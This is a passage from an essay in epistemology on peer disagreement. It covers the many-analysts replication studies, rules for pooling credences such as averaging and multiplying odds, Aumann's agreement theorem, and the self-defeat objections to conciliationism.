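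Uniqueness doesn't entail the equal weight view. If two peers have credences of 0.2 and 0.8, uniqueness guarantees that at least one of them has misjudged the evidence, but it doesn't determine how they should respond to the disagreement. Kelly's argument against the equal weight view, for example, assumes uniqueness. To get from uniqueness to equal weight, a conciliationist also needs a principle like Independence, which prevents either peer from using their own reading of the evidence to decide who made the mistake.

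### What happens when experts analyse the same data

Philosophers can stipulate that two people have the same evidence. Scientists have approximated this by giving many analysts the same dataset and question. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018), 29 teams tested whether football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. The data covered 2,053 players in the top English, French, German and Spanish men's leagues, and recorded how many cards each player had received from each referee he had encountered in his career. Two raters who didn't know the research question had judged the players' skin tones from photographs.

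The teams expressed their results as odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and the median result of 1.31 means that the odds of a red card were 31 percent higher for players with the darkest skin than for those with the lightest. The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect (one that would be unlikely to appear by chance if there were no real difference), and nine did not. The significant effects were all in the same direction.

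Most of the estimates were closer together than the full range suggests, with 24 of the 29 between 1.02 and 1.48. The highest, 2.93, was very imprecise and had a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.11 to 78.66. But the conclusion still depended on which team did the analysis. A team picked at random would have had a 31 percent chance of reporting no significant effect.

Expertise explained little of the variation in the teams' estimates. Silberzahn and colleagues identified nine teams with more statistical experience, and 78 percent of them found a significant effect, compared with 68 percent of the others. Estimates varied about as much in one group as in the other. The analysts also rated one another's methods before seeing the results, and the median estimate was 1.31 for the better-rated methods and 1.28 for the rest.

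Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) ran a similar study in brain imaging, which *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* summarises. Seventy teams tested the same nine hypotheses on one set of brain scans, and no two teams prepared the images in the same way. For five of the hypotheses, between 21 and 37 percent of the teams reported a significant effect. Two readers who each saw only one team's report could easily have got opposite impressions.

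The widest disagreement was over whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) put this question to 73 teams in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*. The teams used two measures of immigration and surveys from 31 countries, which included six questions about government help with things like pensions and health care. They submitted 1,253 statistical models with numerical results. About a quarter of the results showed a significant fall in support, 17 percent showed a significant rise, and most of the rest couldn't be distinguished from no effect. Some teams gave a separate conclusion for each measure of immigration, making 89 conclusions in all. The teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23, and judged that the data couldn't test it in 12.

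To explain the differences, Breznau and colleagues then recorded 107 decisions that at least three teams had in common or that distinguished groups of teams, such as which countries to include and which statistical method to use. Together with the researchers' expertise and prior opinions, these decisions left 95 percent of the variation in the numerical results unexplained. That figure includes variation among the models each team ran. For differences between teams, 82 percent remained unexplained. More expert researchers did not reach more similar results.

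These projects may have used questions that were unusually hard to settle. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026) sought a more representative sample by randomly selecting 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018, balanced across fields. At least five people independently reanalysed the data behind one claim from each study, producing 504 reanalyses.

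The reanalysts reached the original conclusion 74 percent of the time. In 24 percent of cases they found no effect or an inconclusive result, and in 2 percent they found the opposite effect. But all the reanalysts of a study agreed with the original conclusion in only 34 of the 100 studies. They agreed even less about the size of the effects. Only 34 percent of the new estimates were within 0.05 standard deviations of the original, and 57 percent were within 0.20.

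Aczel and colleagues found no sign that analysts who rated themselves more expert were more likely to match the original results, although nearly everyone rated themselves highly. The type of study mattered more. Conclusions from experiments held up more often than those from observational data, probably because experiments leave analysts fewer choices. The analysts had also seen the original papers, which could have pulled some of them towards the published answer, and the project excluded studies whose original results failed an attempt to reproduce them. With less guidance and without that exclusion, the analysts might have disagreed more.

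### Rational differences, mistakes or different questions

Many competent people in these studies got different answers from the same data, which seems to support permissivism, but some of them may have been answering different questions. Defenders commit different fouls from strikers, so an analyst has to decide whether to compare players only with others in the same position. Comparing within positions shows whether, for example, dark-skinned defenders get more red cards than light-skinned defenders. Comparing all players together also includes any difference that comes from the positions they play, so the two analyses could give different answers and both be correct.

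Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objects that the immigration study tested several hypotheses, because it used at least two measures of immigration and covered six areas of policy. Immigration might, for example, reduce support for unemployment benefits without affecting support for pensions. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answer that they wanted to reproduce a common situation in social science, in which researchers have a general hypothesis and some data that seem suitable for testing it. This is a fair defence of the experiment, but in making it they concede that the hypothesis left a lot open to interpretation. Where two teams interpreted it differently, their results don't show that the same evidence supports different credences in the same claim.

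Other differences were due to mistakes. Some teams in the immigration study had to change their results after the organisers found errors in their code. In the football study, several teams adjusted for each player's club and league, but the data gave only his current club, and he might have received his red cards at another. Even good statisticians can make such mistakes, so the weak link between expertise and results doesn't show that all the results were equally reasonable.

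Political opinions might also have influenced the analysts. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reanalyzed the immigration data and reported that researchers' views on immigration policy affected what they found. An earlier version, *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration*, also reported that teams with strong views on either side had used methods that other participants rated lower. If so, part of the spread came from bias, and permissivists would have no reason to defend that part. But Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, traced the result to a coding error that had in effect removed 80 data points from four teams. With the error corrected, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

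Some of the remaining differences probably come from choices that reasonable analysts can make either way. But an analyst's credence is different from the estimate a single analysis produces. Two football analysts could get odds ratios of 1.2 and 1.4 and be equally confident that referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Once they know that other defensible methods give different results, those results are also part of their evidence. A defender of uniqueness could say that all the analyses together support only one rational credence, even if no single analysis is the correct one.

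Silberzahn and colleagues recorded the team leaders' beliefs as well as their results. When the leaders submitted their final reports, they differed widely about how likely it was that referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. After they saw everyone's results and discussed them by email, the standard deviation of their answers on a five-point scale fell from 1.20 to 0.70. The leaders had heard one another's criticisms as well as conclusions, so it isn't clear how much each contributed to the convergence.

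## How far to move: averaging, Bayesian updating and the agreement theorem

The views of the football teams' leaders moved closer together once they had seen one another's results. Conciliationists think peers should do this, but that leaves open how far they should move. Pooling, which means combining several people's credences into one by a formula, gives an exact answer. It began as a way to represent the opinion of a whole group, and later writers turned it into advice for someone who has just learned what others think.

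### Averaging

The simplest formula is the linear average. If your credence in a claim is *p* and your peer's is *q*, you both adopt (*p* + *q*) / 2. With more people, everyone adopts the mean of all the credences. If some people are more reliable than others, you can use a weighted average, with weights that add up to 1. You are steadfast if you give your own credence a weight near 1, and you defer to the others if you give it a weight near 0.

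Splitting the difference means averaging credences, not answers. In the restaurant case, the average answer of $44 could be right only if both friends had made a mistake, but their disagreement is reason to think only that one of them did.

When someone averages her credence with those of several peers one at a time, the result depends on the order in which she meets them. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, imagine someone with a credence of 0.3 who meets a peer at 0.5 and then one at 0.8. If she averages each time, she moves to 0.4 and then to 0.6. If she meets them in the opposite order, she ends up at 0.525, and if she averages all three credences at once, she gets 0.533. She could avoid this by keeping count of the peers she had already included, but she would need a separate count for every claim she had a view on.

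The order also matters when peers learn something new. Suppose two peers have credences of 0.2 and 0.6 in a claim, then get evidence that is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The calculation is easiest in odds, the credence for a claim divided by the credence against it. This evidence multiplies anyone's odds by 4.

If the peers average first, both move to 0.4, which is odds of 2/3. The evidence then raises the odds fourfold to 8/3, a credence of about 0.73. If they update on the evidence first, the peer at 0.2 goes from odds of 1/4 to 1, a credence of 0.5, and the peer at 0.6 goes from odds of 3/2 to 6, a credence of about 0.86. Averaging these gives about 0.68. The order changes the final credence, even though the peers start with the same opinions and receive the same evidence either way.

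Averaging the odds geometrically avoids this. With two people, you multiply their odds together and take the square root, and with *n* people you take the *n*th root. Here is how the two methods compare:

| | Linear average | Geometric mean of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Pool first, then learn | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Learn first, then pool | 0.68 | 0.71 |

The geometric mean gives the same result in either order because learning multiplies both people's odds by 4, and so multiplies their geometric mean by 4 too. Its main drawback is that it gives extreme opinions a lot of influence. If one person's credence is 0.01 and another's is 0.5, the linear average is about 0.26, but the geometric mean of the odds gives about 0.09. If one person's credence is 0, the result is 0 unless someone else's is 1, in which case the result is undefined.

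### What equal weight could mean

Jehle and Fitelson (2009), in *What is the “Equal Weight View”?*, show how hard it is to turn equal weight into an exact rule. In their main example, two peers have credences in every combination of two claims. If we take the claims to be that it will rain on Saturday and that the home team will win, the credences are as follows:

| | Peer who expects a dry day | Peer who expects rain | Average |
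|---|---|---|---|
| Rain and a win | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.325 |
| Rain and no win | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.225 |
| Dry and a win | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.225 |
| Dry and no win | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.225 |

Both peers think that rain would make a win less likely. It would lower one peer's credence in a win from 0.40 to 0.33, and the other's from 0.70 to 0.69. But averaging their credences reverses this shared judgment, so that rain would raise their credence in a win from 0.55 to 0.59.

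The result here also depends on whether the peers average before or after they learn Saturday's weather. If they average first and then learn that it rained, both have a credence of 0.59 in a win. If they average after learning that it rained, their credences of 0.33 and 0.69 average to 0.51.

The higher figure has some justification. One peer gave rain a probability of 0.8 and the other only 0.3, so the rain is some evidence that the peer who expected it is the better judge, and she also expected a win. Her opinion about the match therefore gets more weight if we average before updating on the rain, but not if we average afterwards. The geometric mean gives about 0.51 in either order because it never gives her opinion extra weight. Which result is better depends on whether being right about the weather is a sign of being right about the match.

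People can also be peers about some claims but not others. Two people might be equally good at spotting flying mammals because both know what bats look like, although only one knows which other animals are mammals. If the peer in the table who expects a dry day averaged only her credences about rainy outcomes with the other peer's, and kept her other two, her four credences would add up to 1.25. To make them add up to 1, she would have to change her credences about dry outcomes too, even though she has no reason to treat the other person as her equal about those.

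Jehle and Fitelson consider requiring peers only to come close to splitting the difference. To avoid the problem with the order of learning in this example, the peers would have to miss the midpoint on some claim by at least 1/16, or about 0.06. In other examples they would have to miss it by more than 0.1. Peers who miss the midpoint cannot both end up with the same credence and move equally far, because two people who move equally far can meet only at the midpoint. Jehle and Fitelson leave it to defenders of equal weight to decide which matters more.

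McCutcheon (2019), in *What the "Equal Weight View" is*, criticises their argument but accepts that splitting the difference exactly is a problem. He cites an older proof by Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera that people who treat each other as peers and always split the difference are liable to change their credences inconsistently over time. In special cases, though, Bayesian updating comes close to splitting the difference, so averaging could still be a useful approximation.

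The equal weight view may not require averaging. Weber calls the arithmetic mean its standard interpretation, but Easwaran and colleagues think the view essentially requires only that it not matter whose credence is whose. If you and your peer had started with each other's credences, you should both still end up with the same final credences. Averaging meets this condition, and so do some rules that can make both people more confident than either was at the start.

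### Treating a peer's credence as data

For a Bayesian, a peer's credence is a piece of data like any other. How far it should move you depends on how much more likely she was to report that credence if the claim is true than if it is false. The formula is:

new odds = old odds × (probability of her report if the claim is true / probability of her report if it is false)

Suppose you put the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.4 and a friend puts it at 0.7. You have a record of 100 earlier days when you also said 0.4, and it rained on 40 of them. Your friend said 0.7 on 12 of the 40 wet days and on 6 of the 60 dry ones. Her forecast of 0.7 is therefore three times as likely on a wet day (30 percent) as on a dry one (10 percent). This triples your odds of rain from 2/3 to 2, which raises your credence to about 0.67. You can check this against the record, since it rained on 12 of the 18 days when you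 said 0.4 and she said 0.7.

The effect of her forecast depends on her record. If she had said 0.7 as often on dry days as on wet ones, you should stay at 0.4. If it had rained on 17 of the 18 days, you should move to 0.94, well above her own 0.7. Elga's refined rule, that your response should match your prior trust in the other person, is a version of this approach.

Complete deference is a special case, in which your credence in rain, given that your friend's is 0.7, is also 0.7. Elga points out that even if you trust a forecaster this much, you shouldn't always copy her figure. If she puts the chance of rain at 5 percent, but you have been secretly seeding the clouds, you should adopt the figure she would have given if she had known about the seeding.

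The main difficulty is that hardly anyone has the necessary record. You would need a view about how likely a peer is to report each possible credence, and the number of cases grows very quickly. According to Easwaran and colleagues, someone considering two claims, with two peers who report their credences in tenths, would have to consider more than 300,000 possibilities. If you have just met a professor from a distant university, you probably have no expectations about her credences. Easwaran and colleagues regard Bayesian updating as the correct standard, but look for a simpler rule that gives the same answer in some common cases.

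### Multiplying the odds

The rule they propose is to multiply your odds by your peer's. In terms of credences, both people move to:

*pq* / (*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*))

Easwaran and colleagues take their main example from Christensen. A doctor works out the dose of a drug for a patient and, allowing for her own fallibility, has a credence of 0.97 that it is correct. An equally qualified colleague independently arrives at a credence of 0.96 in the same dose. Averaging would lower the doctor's credence to 0.965, although her colleague has just confirmed her answer. If she instead multiplies her odds of about 32 to 1 by her colleague's 24 to 1, she gets about 776 to 1, and her credence rises to about 0.999. Easwaran and colleagues call this effect synergy.

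Multiplying your odds by your peer's gives the Bayesian answer if she is nine times as likely to report 0.9 when the claim is true as when it is false, four times as likely to report 0.8, and so on. This would be the case with a well-calibrated peer who started from 0.5 and used evidence you didn't have. If she then reported 0.5, you would have no reason to change your own credence.

The three rules often give very different results:

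| Two people's credences | Linear average | Geometric mean of the odds | Multiplied odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 and 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| 0.4 and 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| 0.97 and 0.96 | 0.965 | 0.965 | 0.999 |

All three rules give 0.5 when the two people are equally confident of opposite answers. Philosophers mostly discuss cases like this, and Easwaran and colleagues think this focus has misled philosophers into treating equal weight and averaging as the same thing.

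When you multiply credences, you also have to include every possible answer, not just one answer and its denial. Suppose you have no idea when Bob's birthday is, and Alice tells you her credence is 0.5 for April 8 and 0.5 for April 9. If you consider only whether it is April 8, her odds are even, so multiplying by them leaves your credence at 1/365. If you multiply your credences for all 365 days by hers, you get 0.5 for each of the two dates, which is clearly right.

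### Shared evidence and shared mistakes

The doctors' 0.999 is right only if they are unlikely to be wrong together. Multiplying the odds treats each person as an independent source, so if two people relied on the same evidence, it can count that evidence twice.

For example, if the peers at 0.2 and 0.6 multiply their odds first, they get 3/8, and evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 then raises the odds to 3/2, a credence of 0.6. If each updates on the evidence first, their odds become 1 and 6, which multiply to 6, a credence of 0.86. The second result is higher only because it counts the same evidence twice. Dividing those odds by 4 corrects for this and gives 0.6 again.

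The same thing can happen with background knowledge. Easwaran and colleagues imagine three friends planning a Saturday at the beach in Southern California, where it is sunny 80 percent of the time. If all three have a credence of 0.8 in sunshine just because they know the climate, multiplying their odds gives a credence of about 0.98, although nobody has looked at a forecast. They should stay at 0.8 and move only if someone has further evidence.

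Multiplying credences can work perfectly when people's evidence is separate. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) discusses a proof by Dietrich that, for opinions about objective chances, multiplying in effect adds the other person's evidence to your own. Suppose two engineers with uniform priors study different 40-year periods of a river's history and find no floods. Each puts the chance of a flood next year at 1/42, or 2.4 percent. If they multiply their credences in each possible flood rate, they get 1/82, or 1.2 percent, the same figure either would have calculated from all 80 years. But if both had studied the same 80 years, multiplying would give 1/162, which is the correct figure for 160 years without a flood.

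Epistemic peers usually share their evidence, but this does not always rule out multiplying. The two friends at the restaurant share all their evidence, yet each can still check the other's arithmetic. If both had got $43, they would have had good reason to become more confident, because independent slips rarely produce the same wrong answer. Easwaran and colleagues think multiplying is safe here because the total on the check determines the answer, and neither friend is more likely to slip if the other does.

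The doctors may not be so independent. Suppose both looked up the dose in the same table, which has a 2 percent chance of being wrong. Their agreement makes it very unlikely that either made a slip, but it is no evidence that the table is right. They should then be about 98 percent confident, not 99.9. Asking ten more colleagues who use the same table would hardly help.

The evidence may also not settle the matter, however well people judge it. In another of Easwaran and colleagues' examples, two meteorologists study the same data, which support a credence in rain of either 0.6 or 0.4. Each is 75 percent sure that 0.6 is right, so each has a credence of 0.55 in rain. Once they learn that they agree, they can be 90 percent sure that 0.6 is right, and their credence in rain rises to 0.58. If ten independent meteorologists agreed, their credence would come very close to 0.6 but could never exceed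 it, because their agreement is evidence about what the data support, and even a perfect reading of the data would leave a good deal of doubt about rain. Multiplying their individual odds of rain would instead have given a credence of 0.88.

Double counting also happens when peers have already talked to each other. Suppose your credence is 0.8 and two peers each have 0.6. Multiplying all three odds gives a credence of 0.9. But if the two peers have already combined their opinions in this way, each will report 0.69, and multiplying the three odds will give 0.95, because this counts each peer's original opinion twice.

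Weights can correct for this, but in this rule they are exponents and needn't add up to 1. If you think that five people who overlap are worth three independent ones, you can raise each person's odds to the power 3/5 before multiplying. If all five have a credence of 0.8, this gives about 0.985, compared with 0.999 for full multiplication, which counts them as five independent sources. Raising each person's odds to the power 1/5 gives the geometric mean, which stays at 0.8 and counts the whole group as one person. Most groups of experts are probably somewhere in between. Easwaran and colleagues offer no general formula for choosing the weights, so anyone using them has to judge how much the experts' sources, training and conversations overlap.

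### Aumann's agreement theorem

Pooling rules are shortcuts for people who can't do the full Bayesian calculation. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann 1976) is about people who can. It proves that if two such people have the same prior, and their credences in a claim are common knowledge, those credences are equal. Something is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end. The theorem doesn't require the two people to have the same evidence, or even to know what the other's evidence is.

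A small example shows why common knowledge is such a strong condition. Someone draws a ticket at random from four numbered 1 to 4, and the claim is that the number is 1 or 4. Ruth learns only whether the number is greater than 2, and Paul learns only whether it is 4. Each knows what kind of information the other has. The number drawn is 1.

Ruth knows that the ticket is 1 or 2, so her credence is 1/2. Paul knows that it is 1, 2 or 3, so his is 1/3. Each can work out the other's credence. Ruth knows that Paul's is 1/3 because she knows the ticket isn't 4, and Paul knows that Ruth's would be 1/2 whichever pair she had. They still disagree because their credences aren't common knowledge. As far as Paul knows, the ticket could be 3, in which case Ruth wouldn't know whether his credence was 1/3 or 1.

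Now they take turns to announce their credences:

| Announcement | What it reveals | Tickets still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth: 1/2 | Nothing, since she would say this with either pair | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Paul: 1/3 | The ticket isn't 4, or he would have said 1 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Ruth: 1/2 | The ticket isn't 3, or she would have said 0 | 1, 2 |
| Paul: 1/2 | Nothing more | 1, 2 |

Both are now at 1/2. Ruth said the same thing twice, but Paul learned something from her second announcement because he knew she had heard his. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show in *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982) that an exchange like this always ends in agreement, provided the two people have a common prior and there are only finitely many things each might have learned.

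When the announcements stop revealing anything, Ruth and Paul both know they are in a certain set of possibilities, and each would have their present credence whatever they had learned within that set. The probability of the claim given the whole set is an average of the credences Ruth could have within it. Those are all equal, so the probability must match her present credence. By the same reasoning, it must match Paul's. Because they share a prior, this probability has only one value, so their credences must be equal.

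Paul moves from 1/3 to 1/2 and Ruth stays at 1/2, because he had less information than she did. If they had averaged their first announcements, both would have moved to 5/12, which neither should believe once they have finished exchanging announcements. The theorem therefore supports eventual agreement, but not moving by equal amounts.

Agreement also doesn't guarantee that people have learned everything they could from each other. If two people each see a different one of two tossed coins, each will have a credence of 1/2 that the coins match. They can announce this forever without learning anything, but if they said which side they had seen, both would know the answer at once. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also show that people can repeat the same conflicting credences for any number of rounds before suddenly agreeing, so a long argument that seems fruitless may still be making progress.

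### What the theorem implies about real disagreements

People often keep disagreeing even when they fully know each other's opinions. If the theorem is correct, at least one of its assumptions must be false of them. In *Are Disagreements Honest?* (2004), Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson suspect self-deception. On their view, when two people understand each other and neither will change their opinion, at least one is probably less honest with themselves than they think. A post on the blog Times and Seasons, *Agreeing to Disagree* (2006), quotes their advice to "look for signs of self deception" and to be "a bit more wary of our own judgments when we disagree."

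Critics usually reject the common prior instead. If Ruth and Paul both know that the ticket is 1 or 2, but Paul started out thinking that 1 was twice as likely as 2, he will give 1 a probability of 2/3 while she still gives it 1/2. They can disagree in this way with no information left to share and without either deceiving themselves. Permissivists think that people can rationally start from different priors, so they can accept the theorem without accepting Cowen and Hanson's suspicion. Sharing a prior is also very demanding outside simple games. *The Complexity of Agreement* notes that people would have to share probabilities for every way of reading an ambiguous sentence and every way of weighing evidence.

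The same paper replies that something must have caused any difference between two people's priors, such as their friends, careers or kindergarten teachers, and that they had the same prior before that influence. Their present "priors" would then be the results of different experiences. This reply works only if the influence was evidence and they updated on it correctly. A teacher who gives a child a lasting taste for simple explanations hasn't necessarily given her any evidence that simple explanations are true. Very young children also probably don't have priors about most of the questions that adults argue about.

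Other critics look at assumptions that the usual statement of the theorem leaves out. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015) identifies four in Aumann's proof. For example, the two people must share a prior, and it must be common knowledge that they do. It must also be common knowledge that both update in the proper Bayesian way, and that whenever either knows something, they know that they know it. Paul could learn from Ruth's second announcement only because he was sure she had updated correctly on his 1/3. If she might have made a mistake, her 1/2 wouldn't have ruled out ticket 3.

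Even people who meet all the conditions of the agreement theorem may look unreasonable to a listener. In *Rational dialogues* (2023), Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis argue that any finite conversation, however crazy it sounds, could be rational in some context. So a listener who doesn't know what each person might have learned can't conclude from their stubbornness alone that one of them is being dishonest. Cowen and Hanson's advice to be a bit more wary is still sensible, since self-deception is common and hard to notice in oneself, but the theorem doesn't show that self-deception is the usual cause of disagreement.

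The theorem also doesn't directly apply to peers with the same evidence. If they shared a prior and updated perfectly, they would have agreed before they spoke. Christensen and his friend can disagree about the bill because either may make a mistake, which Aumann's perfect reasoners never do. The theorem can apply to them if we treat the result of each person's mental arithmetic as private information, like Ruth's and Paul's information about the ticket. If they agree on how likely each is to make a mistake, they should end up with the same credence in $43. They can agree on that quite easily if they have a history of splitting checks together. People who disagree about a harder question often also disagree about who is reliable, and they can't assume a common prior about that.

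## Self-defeat, widespread doubt and the needs of research

Philosophers also disagree about how to handle disagreement. Elga, Christensen and Feldman defend the equal weight view or something close to it. Kelly and Wedgwood reject it, and they seem just as able and know the same arguments. A conciliationist who follows her own view should therefore apparently start to doubt it:

1. Conciliationism requires people to lose confidence in a claim when they learn that their peers dispute it.
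2. Conciliationists know that their peers dispute conciliationism.
3. So conciliationism requires conciliationists to lose confidence in conciliationism.

A conciliationist can't reply that Kelly must be a poor judge of this question because he rejects such good arguments. Under Independence, she can't use the reasoning he disputes to discount his opinion.

Critics draw two conclusions from this. One is that nobody who knows about the dispute can go on confidently believing conciliationism. That would be awkward, but the view could still be true, just as it can be true that everyone in a house is asleep even though nobody there could notice it at the time. The more serious charge is that conciliationism is incoherent because people can't follow all of its instructions at once. If so, it can't be the correct account of what rationality requires.

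### Apollo and the baseball game

Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, argues that the equal weight view leads to incoherence, using a story he first wrote in 2007. Adam has persuaded his friend Apollo to live by the view. The next day, Apollo and Telemachus are on their way to a baseball game, having heard the same rumours about whether an injured star will play. Apollo's credence that the star will play is 0.7, which is what the rumours support, and Telemachus's is 0.3. Apollo regards Telemachus as a peer about baseball, so he moves to 0.5.

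Their friend Tom then argues for the right-reasons view and convinces Telemachus. Apollo counts all four of them as peers in philosophy, and they are now split two against two, so his credence in the equal weight view should also be 0.5. Tom points out that this credence is too low for Apollo to assert the view. Apollo agrees to stop defending it but plans to keep using it, and he keeps his credence about the player at 0.5.

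Weatherson thinks Apollo can't coherently stay at 0.5. If one trusted expert put the probability at 0.5 and another put it at 0.7, Apollo should settle on 0.5 only if he were certain that the first expert was the one to trust. His two theories of disagreement are like the two experts, since the equal weight view recommends 0.5 and the right-reasons view recommends 0.7. He could therefore stay at 0.5 only if he were certain of the equal weight view, which the view itself rules out.

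Apollo might compromise on 0.6, halfway between the two recommendations. But then he has moved only a quarter of the way from his own credence towards Telemachus's, and nobody finds that an intuitive response to a peer. Weatherson also argues that Apollo couldn't stop there. Tom and Telemachus give the equal weight view no credence at all, and they don't accept that their dispute with Apollo is a reason to raise that to 0.5. This is a new disagreement, so Apollo has to split the difference again, and then again:

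| Times Apollo has split the difference over the equal weight view | His credence in the view | His credence that the player will play |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.675 |
| Without end | 0 | 0.7 |

He ends up with the credence he started with, which is the one the right-reasons view recommended.

This slide seems avoidable. Tom and Telemachus reject each new compromise only because they reject the equal weight view, and Apollo has already taken that into account. If he lowers his credence each time they repeat that opinion, he counts it more than once. He could reasonably stop at 0.6, but he would still be moving less than the equal weight view requires, so Weatherson's first complaint still holds.

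Apollo might instead stay at 0.5 and admit he is unsure whether 0.5 is the right credence. Weatherson replies that Apollo could then just as well have stayed at 0.7 and admitted he was unsure about that. Weatherson is right that conciliationists need some connection between a person's doubts about their own reasoning and what they believe, since otherwise a peer's disagreement would never have to move anyone. But the connection could be looser than he assumes. The pilot Aisha should lose confidence in her fuel calculation when she learns she may be short of oxygen. It doesn't follow that everyone's credence must always be an average of what the rival theories of rationality recommend. Weatherson originally supported his reply with a stricter principle about justification, but in 2010 he added a note saying he had become less convinced of it.

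### Exempting the view from itself

In *How to disagree about how to disagree*, Elga (2010) accepts that a conciliatory view is incoherent if it applies to every subject. He therefore recommends moving toward peers' opinions on many subjects, but not on disagreement itself. Apollo would then stay certain of the rule, and his credence about the player could stay at 0.5.

Exempting a conciliatory rule from its own advice looks like special pleading. Elga answers by comparing the rule to a consumer magazine that rates toasters, cars and other consumer magazines. If the magazine recommended one toaster and also a rival magazine that favoured a different one, readers couldn't follow both recommendations. The magazine has to rank itself first to be consistent, and Elga thinks the same is true of any basic method for forming beliefs. On his account, a conciliatory rule needs the exemption for the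 same reason every other rule does.

But a magazine that ranks itself first is not necessarily good. If its usual tests favoured the rival, its editors would not make their own magazine more reliable by declaring it the winner. People who form all their beliefs from horoscopes could also make their method consistent by refusing to consult horoscopes about whether to trust them. The comparison shows that conciliationists may need the exception, but it does not show that they have good reason to believe the rule the exception protects.

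Weatherson objects that Elga makes the exception for the wrong kind of belief. Suppose everyone knows that a basket holds two apples, two oranges and no other fruit. One person says that there are four pieces of fruit, and a peer says five. Two philosophers then disagree about how the first two should respond. On Elga's view, the person who said four should become less confident, although what she knows plainly entails that she is right, while the philosopher with the correct theory of disagreement may stay as confident as before. Weatherson thinks that if either of them should be modest, it is the philosopher, because the question about disagreement is difficult and there are intricate arguments on both sides.

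Elga could reply that he makes the exception to keep his rule consistent, not because questions about disagreement are easier. That answers the charge of inconsistency, but it leaves conciliationists certain about one of the most disputed questions in their field. Bogardus would give them a different ground for confidence. He responds to the self-defeat objection with his idea that people sometimes "just see" that something is true and don't have to balance what they see against a peer's report. This idea is less convincing for a theory of disagreement than for 2 + 2 = 4, since Kelly has considered the equal weight view very carefully and doesn't see that it is true.

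Christensen makes no exception. He argues that almost any sensible principle of modesty could undermine itself. Suppose I accept a claim after thinking casually about it for ten minutes, then learn that many people who are cleverer and better informed than me have studied it for years and all independently reject it. Surely I shouldn't go on believing it. But the claim might be this very principle of modesty, in which case following it would mean giving it up. That possibility doesn't show that the principle is false.

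This is a good answer to the charge that a principle must be false if it can require people to stop believing it, but it leaves open which credence Apollo should have. Christensen accepts that someone in Apollo's position may have to fall short of one rational ideal or another, because taking one's own fallibility seriously can conflict with keeping one's beliefs in line with one's theory of rationality.

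Apollo may be able to follow the rule without believing it, just as people speak grammatically without having a theory of grammar. *Should we be dogmatically conciliatory?* concludes that if conciliationism is right, it may be right to keep conciliating however objectionable this seems to oneself and to others. Apollo can follow a rule while doubting it, whereas he cannot buy only one toaster and also buy only a different one. So the charge of outright incoherence seems too strong, although Apollo would be in the uncomfortable position of relying on a rule that he thinks has an even chance of being wrong.

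### Whether conciliationism can be rescued

Dixon (2024), in *No hope for conciliationism*, argues that all such replies almost certainly fail, whether they deny that the view undermines itself or accept that it does and try to show that this isn't serious. Justin (2025), in *More Hope for Conciliationism*, sets out the argument against attempts to defend the view as follows:

1. An argument adequately defends conciliationism only if epistemic peers do not dispute its premises or its reasoning.
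2. Epistemic peers almost certainly will dispute its premises or its reasoning.
3. So the argument almost certainly fails to defend conciliationism adequately.

This would apply to Elga's exception, Christensen's principle of modesty and any later defence, because philosophers dispute nearly everything. Dixon concludes that conciliationists should abandon their view, as anyone should abandon a view that is almost certainly hopeless.

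Justin rejects the first premise. He says Dixon treats conciliationism as a rule that peers should suspend judgment when one believes a claim and the other disbelieves it. It is unclear what this rule requires of two scientists if one thinks a treatment has no effect and the other has already suspended judgment. A rule about credences covers both cases and doesn't always lead to suspension. If most peers in a group favour conciliationism and only a few strongly reject it, the group could average its credences and still be fairly confident that conciliationism is true.

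For example, if eight philosophers had a credence of 0.9 in conciliationism and two had 0.1, the average would be 0.74, so a premise can be disputed and still be usable. But if five philosophers were on each side, the average would be 0.5, and Justin himself describes the reception of the view as largely negative. He claims only that a conciliatory view could survive, and his example supports that. The example doesn't help with Weatherson's problem, because with a credence of 0.74 in the equal weight view and 0.26 in the right-reasons view, Apollo's compromise about the player would be about 0.55, not the 0.5 that equal weight recommends.

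Dixon's argument is also less decisive than it seems, because philosophers dispute its premises. A conciliationist who gives weight to Justin's objections shouldn't be very confident that her view is hopeless. Perhaps she can say only that she finds conciliationism plausible but can't be sure of it given the state of the debate, which is much less damaging than incoherence.

### Whether equal weight would dissolve controversial beliefs

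The equal weight view seems to require a similar loss of confidence in beliefs about politics, religion, ethics and much of science. Elga calls this the problem of spinelessness. If your peers are spread evenly over five incompatible positions on some question, it seems you should have a credence of about 0.2 in each. People would apparently have to give up their convictions on controversial subjects.

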